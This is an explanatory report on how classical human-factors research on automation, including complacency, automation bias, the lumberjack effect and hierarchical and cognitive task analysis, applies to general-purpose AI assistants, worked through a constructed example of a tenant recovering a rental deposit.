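# Applying classical automation frameworks to general-purpose AI assistants

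## Classical automation and general-purpose assistants

Human factors is the study of how people perform with tools and systems, and designers use it to make those systems safe and effective to work with. From the middle of the twentieth century, much of the field turned to automation and studied what happens to people when a machine takes over part of their job. This work produced definitions, scales and experimental findings, many of them about pilots and plant operators. People who have to judge conversational assistants such as ChatGPT now use the same material. Some of it applies, but some depends on features of autopilots that chatbots don't share.

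### The machines the field grew up with

In cockpits, researchers studied autopilots that hold a heading or altitude, computers that manage the route, and alarms that warn of terrain or other traffic. In chemical plants and power stations, they studied process control, where controllers keep a temperature or pressure near a set value while operators watch the displays and answer the alarms. They also studied undersea teleoperators, which are remotely controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that work at depths dangerous for divers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation that people still cite.

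One laboratory system from that line of work was SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled teleoperator that Brooks and Sheridan describe in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine did the well-defined subtasks under supervision. To program it to take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button to record the position, entered a grasp of a set force, and recorded a second position with the gripper turned 180 degrees. The operator then added a small pull away from the bolt and a test of the force on the arm. If the force exceeded a threshold, the nut was still on, so the program moved the arm back, opened the gripper and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could save the sequence, run it later with one button,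 and stop it at any time by pressing STOP or pulling on the control stick.

Classical automation means machines of this kind, and five of their features recur in cockpits and control rooms. The machine had a defined function, such as removing nuts or holding an altitude. It worked in fixed modes, which are settings that determine how a system responds until someone changes them. SUPERMAN, for example, had separate modes for standing by, defining a program, editing it, executing it and handing back control. The machine's behaviour was repeatable, since the same commands under the same conditions produced the same movements. The operator had trained for the job, which was necessary because there were sixteen command buttons to learn. Anyone could check the outcome, for example by looking at whether the nut was off the bolt.

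None of this held perfectly. Pilots have sometimes misread which mode an autopilot was in, and the engineers who built undersea systems knew that many undersea tasks differ each time. They left that variation to the operator, so even when the job was open-ended, the machine handled only a bounded part of it. This is easy to miss in the old literature, and it matters here because a conversational assistant takes on the open-ended part itself.

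### Four stages, and what happens to the person watching

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, introduced the field's usual way of describing which part of a job a machine has taken over. They took a simplified four-step model of how people handle information (sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding) and matched a type of automation to each step. An airliner's collision avoidance system illustrates all four types.

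Information acquisition is the gathering of data. The system queries nearby aircraft by radio and gets their distance and altitude from the replies. Information analysis turns the data into an estimate or a prediction. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time left, which is 30 seconds for an aircraft five nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots. Decision selection picks a course of action, here an instruction to climb or descend. Action implementation carries it out. The pilot does this by hand on many airliners, but the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre on some Airbus aircraft.

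Each stage can have its own degree of automation, so a system as a whole may not have a single level. For example, two airliners might use the same equipment for the first three stages and differ only in whether the pilot or the autopilot moves the controls.

As machines took over more of these stages, the operator's job changed from doing to overseeing. Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in, but does not do the task by hand. The machine has sensors and a computer of its own and can run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, and the person reprograms it or takes over from time to time. (Sheridan later split the supervisor's work into five functions.)

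Complacency is the tendency to monitor automation less closely than the situation requires. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They also found that simple practice did not overcome it.

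Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook what it omits, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because a faulty display indicated that it had failed, and errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no alarm sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts and novices, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

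Training gave the operators in the older studies knowledge of their machine but did not make them immune to trusting it too much, so that last finding undermines a simple contrast between careful professionals and gullible chatbot users. A review of research up to 2010 could not establish how people fare when they have no training and the machine has no fixed job.

### What a general-purpose assistant is

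A general-purpose assistant is a conversational system that accepts requests on almost any subject. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, in contrast to systems that specialise in one function or domain. It also distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. This distinction matters when testing an assistant, because its developer can alter the system or replace the model without changing the product's name.

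The output of an assistant is stochastic, which means that chance plays a part in it, so the same request can produce different answers. The model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *T* is the temperature, a number that the developer sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

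Suppose a letter so far reads "Please return my deposit within", and the candidates for the next word at *T* = 1 are "14", "30" and "seven", with invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two runs of the same request will choose the same word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "14" rises to about 0.78, and the two runs agree about 65% of the time. A whole letter takes hundreds of such draws, and each one changes the probabilities for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different argument. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most likely token. This removes most of the variation, but not always all of it, because tiny rounding differences on the servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

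Random variation in an assistant's output does no harm in the wording of a letter, and may even help, but it is a problem in a deadline fixed by statute. Bengio and colleagues observe that current systems give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs and also for inputs that are merely similar. Inconsistency across similar inputs may trouble users more, because few people send the same message twice, while many reword a question and assume they are asking the same thing.

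Unlike SUPERMAN, a general-purpose assistant has no defined function. It may have a few modes on a menu, but a user can also change how it responds by giving it a one-sentence instruction mid-conversation. Its behaviour does not repeat exactly, and whether anyone can check the outcome depends on the request.

An assistant becomes an agent when it carries out a series of actions with tools, such as sending mail or changing files, with limited human input. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers build agents by wrapping the model in additional software, known as scaffolding, that gives it memory, a web browser or the use of a computer, so that it can plan a step, take it and go on to the next. The border is blurred, because an assistant that searches the web before it answers has already used a tool, but its user receives only text, whereas an agent's actions change things outside the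 conversation. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, now sells a personal agent named Dots. The Russian trade site Sostav (2026) reports in *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* that Dots can look for information, prepare documents, develop software and track price changes by itself, through a computer and connected applications, and that OpenAI is extending it to Plus subscribers.

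### Who uses assistants

By December 2026, OpenAI claimed more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Three years earlier, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. The paying customers include businesses as well as individual subscribers, so roughly nine in ten users pay nothing.

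Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* that the last 200 million weekly users arrived in about two months. If so, roughly one weekly user in six that autumn was new or had recently returned. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the claims in that interview are the company's own, and they cover only one product. Even if the true figures are much lower, no classical system had a body of operators anything like this one.

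The best breakdown of what people use ChatGPT for is a little old. DeepLearning.AI's *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study that OpenAI carried out with a Harvard economist in 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of conversations, writing for 28.1% and the search for information for 21.3%. Personal use was growing relative to work use, and users had become more likely to be young and female. In a more recent account, Fry told Kantrowitz that people first came for help with writing and code, and that over the past year they have also begun looking up people and places and asking about money and health. He gave no percentages, so his account is better read as showing only the direction of the change.

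Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that it exceeds half the population in some and is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They add that performance tends to decline in languages other than English, so two people who ask the same question in different languages may get answers of different quality.

Airlines select their pilots, train them on a particular aircraft and retest them at intervals, but nobody does this for the users of an assistant. Gentile, in *Exploring user interaction challenges with large language models*, applies the research on automation to this problem and argues that people without technical expertise have a limited understanding of what language models can and cannot do. He recommends an interface that constantly states the tool's specific purpose and limits in plain language, instead of vaguely warning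 that it may sometimes be wrong. This is good advice for an autopilot, and a manufacturer can follow it, but a general-purpose assistant has no specific purpose to state. A list of everything it does well and badly would be impractically long, and a short version would tend to become as vague as the warning Gentile rightly criticizes.

### The deposit example

The following case is constructed. A tenant has moved out of a rented flat, and her landlord has kept the whole deposit, citing a stained carpet and the cost of repainting. She has photographs from the day she moved in but no signed inventory. She has no legal training. She opens an assistant on her phone and, in a single conversation, makes four requests:

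1. She asks what the law allows a landlord to deduct from a deposit.
2. She describes her evidence and asks whether her case is strong.
3. She asks for a draft letter that demands the money back.
4. She asks the assistant to send the letter and pursue the reply.

The assistant can answer the first request from a legal text, provided it has the right country and the current version. The second has no answer to look up. A tribunal might give one months later, but if the two sides settle, there will never be one. The third has many acceptable answers and a few bad ones, such as a letter that admits to the stain. The fourth makes the assistant an agent, so its mistakes affect other people. It might send the landlord a wrong deadline, or accept when the landlord offers half.

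In a cockpit, these four would probably be separate pieces of equipment, each with its own controls and its own chapter in the manual. A general-purpose assistant handles all four through the same text box and responds in the same fluent prose. Visible boundaries may become even rarer, since Fry told Kantrowitz that OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes and remove the switch between them.

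The tenant can't reasonably be expected to work out which parts of this conversation to trust, so other people have to judge that before she opens the app. A designer decides whether the assistant must show her the letter and get her approval before sending it. An evaluator decides how many times to ask the question about deductions, in how many wordings, and what counts as a right answer to the question about her chances. A buyer, such as a housing charity that wants to offer the assistant to its clients, has to read the evaluator's results and judge whether the people in the test resemble those clients. A regulator has to write rules for a product whose uses nobody can list in advance.

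## Testing whether an automation finding applies to an assistant

Whether an old finding about automation applies to a chatbot depends on why the finding came out as it did. An evaluator who doesn't ask why may apply it just because a chatbot is also automation, or dismiss it just because a chatbot is nothing like an autopilot.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with office software in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*. They reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that the tasks studied were mostly sensory and motor, often performed in emergencies. They concluded that the findings could not be applied directly to office work, and used them instead to develop propositions for further research. This approach is careful, but it doesn't much help someone who has to approve or reject a product next month.

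A test with four steps gives a usable answer for one finding at a time:

1. State the finding and its size. This means writing down what the researchers compared, what they measured and how large the difference was. "Automation makes people complacent" is too vague to test.
2. List its scope conditions. A scope condition is a feature of the task, the users or the system that was present when researchers obtained the finding, and on which it may depend.
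3. Name the mechanism that is thought to produce the finding.
4. Ask whether that mechanism is present when people use an assistant.

A study's conditions could be listed indefinitely, but a condition matters only if it affects the mechanism behind the finding. Naming the mechanism therefore limits the list. For example, everyone in a flight simulator is seated, but the list can leave this out because nobody supposes that complacency depends on sitting.

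The result is one of four verdicts. "Same" means the mechanism is present and nothing about the assistant changes its strength. "Stronger" means something that used to limit the mechanism is gone, and "weaker" means something new limits it. "Unknown" means nobody can tell yet, often because several mechanisms could explain the finding and only some of them are present. Evaluators can use an "unknown" verdict to decide what to measure, but not to assume that the effect is zero.

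### The lumberjack effect and its size

The lumberjack effect is the finding that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the effect in a meta-analysis, pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

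One system counted as more automated than another if it automated a given stage to a higher level, automated a later stage, or both. For example, a system that sorts incoming data ranks below one that sorts the data and recommends an action. This rule cannot rank a system that does an early stage completely against one that does a late stage partially, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

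Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, and treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. If every condition has a different degree of automation, the formula is:

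τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*(*P* − *T*))

*P* is the number of pairs of conditions. The more automated condition did better in *C* of these pairs and worse in *D*, and the two conditions tied in *T*. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and the most automated one does better than the other two, which tie. Then *P* is 3, *C* is 2, *D* is 0 and *T* is 1, so τ = 2/√6, or about 0.82.

Sixteen experiments measured routine performance on the main task while the automation worked. The average correlation (tau) was 0.51 (p < 0.001), so more automation usually went with better performance. Nine experiments measured return-to-manual performance, or how well people did the task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. The average there was −0.34 (p = 0.03). Five of the nine showed the expected pattern of worse manual performance with more automation, three showed essentially no relation,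 and one showed the opposite. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11 experiments), as did reported workload (−0.24 across 12).

The evidence about failure is weaker than the effect's reputation suggests. Its p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Tau also measures how consistently the conditions are ordered, not how far apart they are. An experiment in which operators reacted two seconds late and one in which they lost the aircraft could both have a tau of −1.

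Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments where the extra automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. They therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. People are likely to apply this advice to chatbots, since a chatbot that tells the tenant what to do about her deposit has crossed the same boundary. However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the same three researchers ran both. (The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning have wider doubts about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system.)

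For the first step of the test, the finding is that people who had used more automation in a laboratory task tended to do that task worse by hand after the automation failed completely. The size of this effect in practical terms, such as errors or minutes, is unknown.

### Who the operators were

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, question whether findings like this one extend to generative AI. They argue that researchers established the classical effects, such as the lumberjack effect, "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains", whereas generative AI automates all four stages at once for untrained users in unrestricted domains. They leave open whether these effects will persist, intensify or change into something else.

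Collision avoidance on some Airbus aircraft already automates all four stages, so assistants are not the first systems to do this. A chatbot counts as automating all four only because Pak and colleagues call the fourth stage "action specification", whereas Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens called it "action implementation". An assistant that drafts a tenant's letter to a landlord specifies an action, but someone still has to send the letter. An agent that sends the letter itself reaches the fourth stage under either definition.

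The phrase "exclusively in trained operators" does not describe the meta-analysis well. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and another used Air Force personnel who had never done the experimental task. Only three used experts, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, although three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

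Participants did get some practice before the measurements began, though the amount varied between experiments. If "trained" means only that, Pak and colleagues are right. But a student who has practised for a session is much closer to the tenant with her phone than an airline captain is, and the word probably makes readers think of someone like the captain. The scope conditions for the lumberjack effect should therefore include brief practice on the task but not professional training.

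Pak and colleagues' point about bounded domains holds up much better, since each experiment gave people a defined job, such as managing faults in a simulated spacecraft. People who repeat one task with one machine can learn where it goes wrong, but someone who asks an assistant about tenancy law one day and a skin rash the next learns little from the first question that helps with the second. Pak and colleagues are therefore right to stress that assistants break the old conditions all at once. A difference in training that had no visible effect in a simulator could still matter when the tasks keep changing.

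The list also needs a condition for the kind of failure. In the return-to-manual measurements, the automation stopped working and people had to take over. Assistants do have outages, but they more often fail by giving a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one. Onnasch and colleagues did include experiments in which people followed wrong advice or missed something that the automation had missed, but they counted those errors as signs of poor situation awareness. The figure of −0.34 therefore does not measure what the tenant will do with an invented statute and should not be cited for that purpose.

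### Why more automation might make failure worse

There are at least three candidate mechanisms in the meta-analysis, and they don't all apply to an assistant.

When a machine handles a task well, its operator attends to other things and can lose track of the process. This causes trouble when the machine breaks down only if the process has moved on in the meantime. If a tenant loses her connection just after asking an assistant what a landlord may deduct from her deposit, she still has the same question and can put it to a search engine. But if an agent has exchanged six messages with the landlord before it stops, she is in much the same position as a plant operator whose controller has just tripped. She takes over a negotiation that she hasn't read, and she may not know that the agent has already conceded the cost of the carpet.

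Another mechanism is the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember material better if they produced it themselves. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing one's own actions supports awareness in a similar way, and that this is why failures do more harm when the automation chooses the actions. The mechanism applies whenever an assistant writes something its user could have written. A tenant who drafts her own letter, for example, has to decide which photographs matter, and will probably remember why when the landlord disputes them.

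The last finding is loss of practice, in which an operator who no longer does a task by hand gets worse at it. How far this applies to an assistant depends on the request. The tenant recovering a deposit has no skill to lose, because most people do this only once or twice in their lives. But a student who asks an assistant to do algebra exercises loses the practice they were meant to provide.

### The case for continuity

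In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) are more confident in the old research than Pak and colleagues are. Their title refers to the "ironies of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The central irony is that a more advanced system may depend more on its human operator. They gathered studies in which people lost time or made mistakes with generative AI, many of them about programmers using the coding tool GitHub Copilot. They sorted the difficulties into four problems and matched each with older research. All four problems remain in the 2025 journal version.

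The closest match is the shift from producing work to evaluating it. Automation moved pilots' workload into supervision, and they reported spending more time trying to understand the automation and less time flying. Programmers described working with Copilot as proofreading. In one of the studies that Simkute and colleagues cite, programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. One programmer in another study reported understanding generated code less well than code written by hand, as the generation effect would predict. The main difference is that programmers can take time to read the code, while pilots have to understand the aircraft as it moves.

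Simkute and colleagues also describe unhelpful changes to the way people work, but these resemble the older automation findings less closely. When paper mills moved their operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Simkute and colleagues compare this to a programmer who gets code from Copilot and misses the discussion around an answer on a website such as Stack Overflow. But the programmer has lost other people's opinions rather than signals from the machinery, and can get them back by opening a browser. Users also have the new and difficult task of writing prompts, for which the older research offers only the general parallel that automation tends to create extra tasks.

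The finding about interruptions applies well to Copilot but poorly to a chatbot. Experiments had shown that people resume a task more quickly if the interruption comes at a natural break, and programmers complained that Copilot's long code suggestions appeared while they were thinking. Copilot offers suggestions without being asked, whereas a conversational assistant normally waits for a question, so the verdict for the tenant would be "weaker". That verdict might need revising for an agent that stops to ask for her approval.

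The remaining problem is that automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Autopilots reduced pilots' workload in straight flight, when it was already low, and increased it during landing, when they had to reprogram the system while doing everything else. Programmers likewise trusted generative AI most with short or repetitive code. But this evidence is partly about confidence, and a tool that people trust only with easy work hasn't necessarily made the hard work harder. The programming studies are also from 2023 and earlier, and current models can do much of what was hard then.

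The matches show that people who use generative AI run into difficulties that human factors researchers would recognise, so designers can borrow remedies and try them. The matches are weaker evidence that the causes are the same. Testing the lumberjack effect also requires varying the degree of automation, which few of the studies did. In one that did, Chen and Chan found that both expert and non-expert writers produced worse advertising copy when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave feedback on theirs. More automation therefore made *routine* performance worse, which contradicts the half of the lumberjack effect that has the best classical evidence.

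### Experiments with language models

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of return-to-manual performance. In three online experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the first, people with the assistant worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers had loaded the assistant with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems.

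| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved after losing the assistant | Problems solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the first is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and an assistant can easily help a weak student solve three. The assisted group may therefore have kept more people who were poor at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without help, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6.

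People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems. The difference was significant in the first experiment (20% versus 11%) and the third (8% versus 1%), but not in the second (10% versus 7%). Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, and suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take.

This looks like the lumberjack pattern, in which performance is better with help and worse once the help is removed. Losing track of a process cannot explain the worse performance, because each problem was new. Lack of practice can explain at least some of it, because the unassisted group had spent the whole session doing fractions by hand. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice.

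The experiments compare having an assistant with having none, so they don't show whether more automation does more harm. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This may be a sign that more automation does more harm, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The 37 who reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, so people who made different choices probably differed to begin with.

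Other researchers have studied wrong answers, which are a more common way for an assistant to fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to get either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians who got flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

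Automation bias thus appears with a language model much as it did with cockpit displays, and 20 hours of instruction did not prevent it. But without a group that worked without AI, we can't tell how much of the gap arose because bad advice hurt performance and how much because good advice improved it. A 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group did include such a group (Harvard Business School, 2026). On a managerial task that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it.

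The effort needed to check or correct a suggestion also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. To check a deadline, the tenant has to find the statute, which takes far more effort than glancing at a second instrument.

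Some evidence also points away from over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the West Point military academy with the general public and finds that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that, in a simulated rescue task, help from a language model increased victims rescued per step but did not significantly increase the total. Expertise made no significant difference to the benefit, which fits the classical experiments, although a non-significant result is weak evidence that experts and novices are alike.

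### The verdict, and an experiment that could change it

For assistants in general, the verdict on the lumberjack effect is "unknown", because the effect concerns degrees of automation and experiments with language models have mostly compared help with no help. Verdicts for particular uses are a little more definite. If a student practises with an assistant and then loses it, the verdict is "same" for the direction of the effect, and the likely mechanism is a lack of unaided practice. For the tenant's single question about deductions, "weaker" is reasonable if the assistant goes offline, because there is no running process to lose track of. If the assistant gives her a wrong answer, the relevant finding is automation bias, which needs a separate run of the test.

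The best guess is that the effect is stronger when an agent negotiates on the tenant's behalf, because all the conditions for losing track are present and she has not had even the practice session that students got in the laboratory. This prediction is based on the mechanism, and none of the experiments above tests it.

Pak and colleagues disagree with Simkute and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Pak and colleagues do not claim that the old effects disappear, and Simkute and colleagues do not claim that generative AI is the same as an autopilot. In practice, they disagree about how far a designer can rely on the old findings before anyone has repeated the experiments, and a suitable experiment could settle much of this disagreement.

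Deposit disputes would make a good task, if a housing lawyer settled the correct answers in advance. One group would work alone. A second would have an assistant that only finds the relevant law, a third would have one that also assesses the evidence, and a fourth would have one that also recommends what to do and writes the letter. Half of each group would first get an hour of instruction and practice. After the assistant had given a run of good answers, the researchers would take it away from some people and have it give others a wrong deadline.

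If the continuity view is right, performance after the failure should get worse from the second group to the fourth, with the steepest drop where the assistant starts to recommend actions, and the pattern should be similar with and without instruction. If training matters as Pak and colleagues suspect, the drop should differ between participants with and without instruction. To test their point about unrestricted domains, the researchers could run a second version that mixes the deposit disputes with unrelated questions about health, money and travel. A steeper drop in the mixed version would support a stronger effect in unrestricted domains, and a shallower drop would support a weaker one.

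The researchers would have to write the wrong answers beforehand and show the same ones to everyone in a given group. If the model produced its own mistakes, some people would happen to get an obvious error and others a subtle one, and these differences could easily hide the effect the researchers were looking for.

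## Describing the work when the tasks have no fixed boundary

Designers of classical automation need a description of the whole job before they can sensibly give part of it to a machine. Researchers planning an experiment on deposit disputes likewise have to write down what the participants are trying to achieve, which steps it takes and what counts as a mistake. Human factors has two well-established methods for producing such a description. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into parts, while cognitive work analysis maps what is possible in a given setting. Both require someone to say in advance where the work begins and ends, which nobody can do for a general-purpose assistant.

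### Hierarchical task analysis

In *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), Annett recounts how he and others developed the method in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion methods listed a worker's actions, which suited repetitive manual jobs. A process operator may reach the same goal by different actions on different days, so Annett and his colleagues began with the goal. Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006) lists later uses in ergonomics, including interface design, error prediction and the division of work between people and machines.

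The analyst states the goal as a state of affairs that someone could check, divides it into sub-goals, and divides those again. The resulting units are called operations. Each operation has a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback that shows when the goal has been reached. When someone hammers in a nail, for example, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is hammering, and the feedback is a nail flush with the wood. A plan sets the order of the operations. It can be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on conditions, or an instruction to do several things at once. The sub-goals should not overlap and should together cover everything the main goal requires.

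An analyst could go on dividing forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. The usual one is to stop when *p* × *c* is acceptably small, where *p* is the probability of failing at an operation and *c* is the cost of failing. Annett traces the thinking behind this to a point about errors in complex systems. If the errors of the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

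If two parts have errors with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the total variance is 10. Halving the larger error reduces this to 3.25, while halving the smaller one only reduces it to 9.25. It therefore makes sense to find the few operations that cause most of the error and leave the others alone.

### The demand letter as a hierarchy

The tenant's third request, for a letter that demands her deposit back, suits this method well. One possible analysis looks like this:

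- Goal 0: The tenant has a letter that claims the right sum on correct grounds, and she is willing to send it.
  - 1: Establish the facts (the dates, the sum, the landlord's reasons and her evidence).
  - 2: Establish the law (the country or region, the permitted deductions and any deadline).
  - 3: Write the draft.
    - 3.1: State the sum and when it was due.
    - 3.2: Answer the claim about the carpet.
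    - 3.3: Answer the claim about repainting.
    - 3.4: Set a deadline and say what will follow if the landlord misses it.
  - 4: Check the draft against the facts and the law.
- Plan 0: Do 1 and 2 in either order, then 3, then 4. If 4 turns up an error, go back to the step that caused it. Stop when the tenant approves the letter.
- Plan 3: Do 3.1. Do 3.2 and 3.3 only if the landlord has given those reasons. Then do 3.4.

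Suppose there is a 20% chance that the greeting is awkward, which would cost the tenant perhaps £1 in goodwill, and a 5% chance that the draft admits to the stain, which would cost her £300. For the stopping rule, *p* × *c* is then £0.20 for the greeting and £15 for the admission. An analyst who accepts anything under £2 can ignore the greeting but has to divide 3.2 further, for instance into describing what the photographs show and leaving out any statement about who caused the stain. These figures are invented, and Annett concedes that analysts often have to estimate *p* and *c* because they lack data.

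The right amount of detail also depends on who does the work. Annett notes that a training programme for complete novices may need a much finer analysis than a study of how experts would cope with new equipment. A housing lawyer can take "check the draft" as a single instruction, but the tenant needs to know what to check for.

An assistant makes this calculation harder. Its output varies randomly, so the analyst has to estimate *p* over many drafts, and again whenever the developer changes the model. Its errors are also likely to be correlated across steps. If it assumes the wrong country at step 2, the deadline at 3.4 will probably be wrong, and so will the check at step 4 if the same assistant does it.

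### When the goal moves

Suppose the tenant reads the draft and then mentions that the landlord is an old friend of her father's. She now wants half the money and no quarrel. The hierarchy still describes a demand letter, so an evaluator who followed it would mark a suitably gentle reply as a failure. Plans can allow for changes of goal, since Annett distinguishes active goals from latent ones that people may pursue if certain conditions arise. However, the analyst has to anticipate each condition, and the tenant herself may not notice that her goal has changed.

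The bigger difficulty is defining the goal at the top of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a how-to guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), makes defining the task the first step. Annett adds that designers, managers, operators and others with a stake in the work should agree on its goals and on how to measure them. An analyst at a refinery can bring these people together to do this, but an assistant's developer mostly doesn't know its users' goals, and the users themselves may settle on them only during the conversation.

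If a developer makes "help the user" the top-level goal, the sub-goals are supposed to be exhaustive, and nobody can list everything people want help with. General steps such as "understand the request" and "compose a reply" would cover all of it, but they would make the analysis useless for finding errors, because an invented deadline and an admission about the carpet would both come under "compose a reply".

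Even enthusiasts disagree about how far the method can be used for prediction. The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, describes it as a tool for existing tasks, with no predictive use. Annett is less strict. He thinks few designs are wholly new, so a designer can learn from a comparable existing system. For the demand letter, the comparable system could be an adviser at a housing charity who writes such letters every week. Hierarchical task analysis therefore still works for a single request, but someone has to pick out that request by other means.

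*Human Tool* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and agents, instead has the language model do the analysis for each request as it arrives. Its prompt tells the model to set an overall goal, break it into tasks and sub-tasks, and label each one as work for the AI or work that needs the user. The model then tracks which tasks are complete, in progress or waiting for the user. This handles the tenant's change of mind well, because the model can draw up a new list. But the list doesn't exist until someone makes a request, so a designer can't inspect it before release. The decomposition step also has no stopping rule, so it includes no estimate of which failures would be serious. A model that has misunderstood the tenancy might easily leave out the step that would have exposed the mistake.

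### Cognitive work analysis

Operators usually have a procedure for a fault that designers foresaw, but studies of complex systems suggested that the greatest threats came from unforeseen events, for which there could be no procedure. Cognitive work analysis, developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues, therefore describes the limits within which people can act and leaves them to find a course of action inside those limits. In a thesis on the method, Jenkins explains that each phase identifies constraints on the system, and argues that designers can use these constraints to help people cope with unexpected situations.

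Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* sets out five phases. Applied to the deposit, they would go roughly as follows:

1. Work domain analysis describes what the system is for and what it contains, whoever is using it. Here this means the rules on deposits, the flat, the evidence and the money.
2. Control task analysis identifies what people have to decide or achieve, such as whether the tenant should accept an offer of half.
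3. Strategies analysis sets out the different ways of doing it. She might negotiate, use a dispute scheme if one exists, or go to court.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who does what. The tenant, the assistant and a charity's adviser could share the work in several ways.
5. Worker competencies analysis identifies the knowledge and skills that people need. The tenant, for example, has to be able to recognise an answer based on another country's law.

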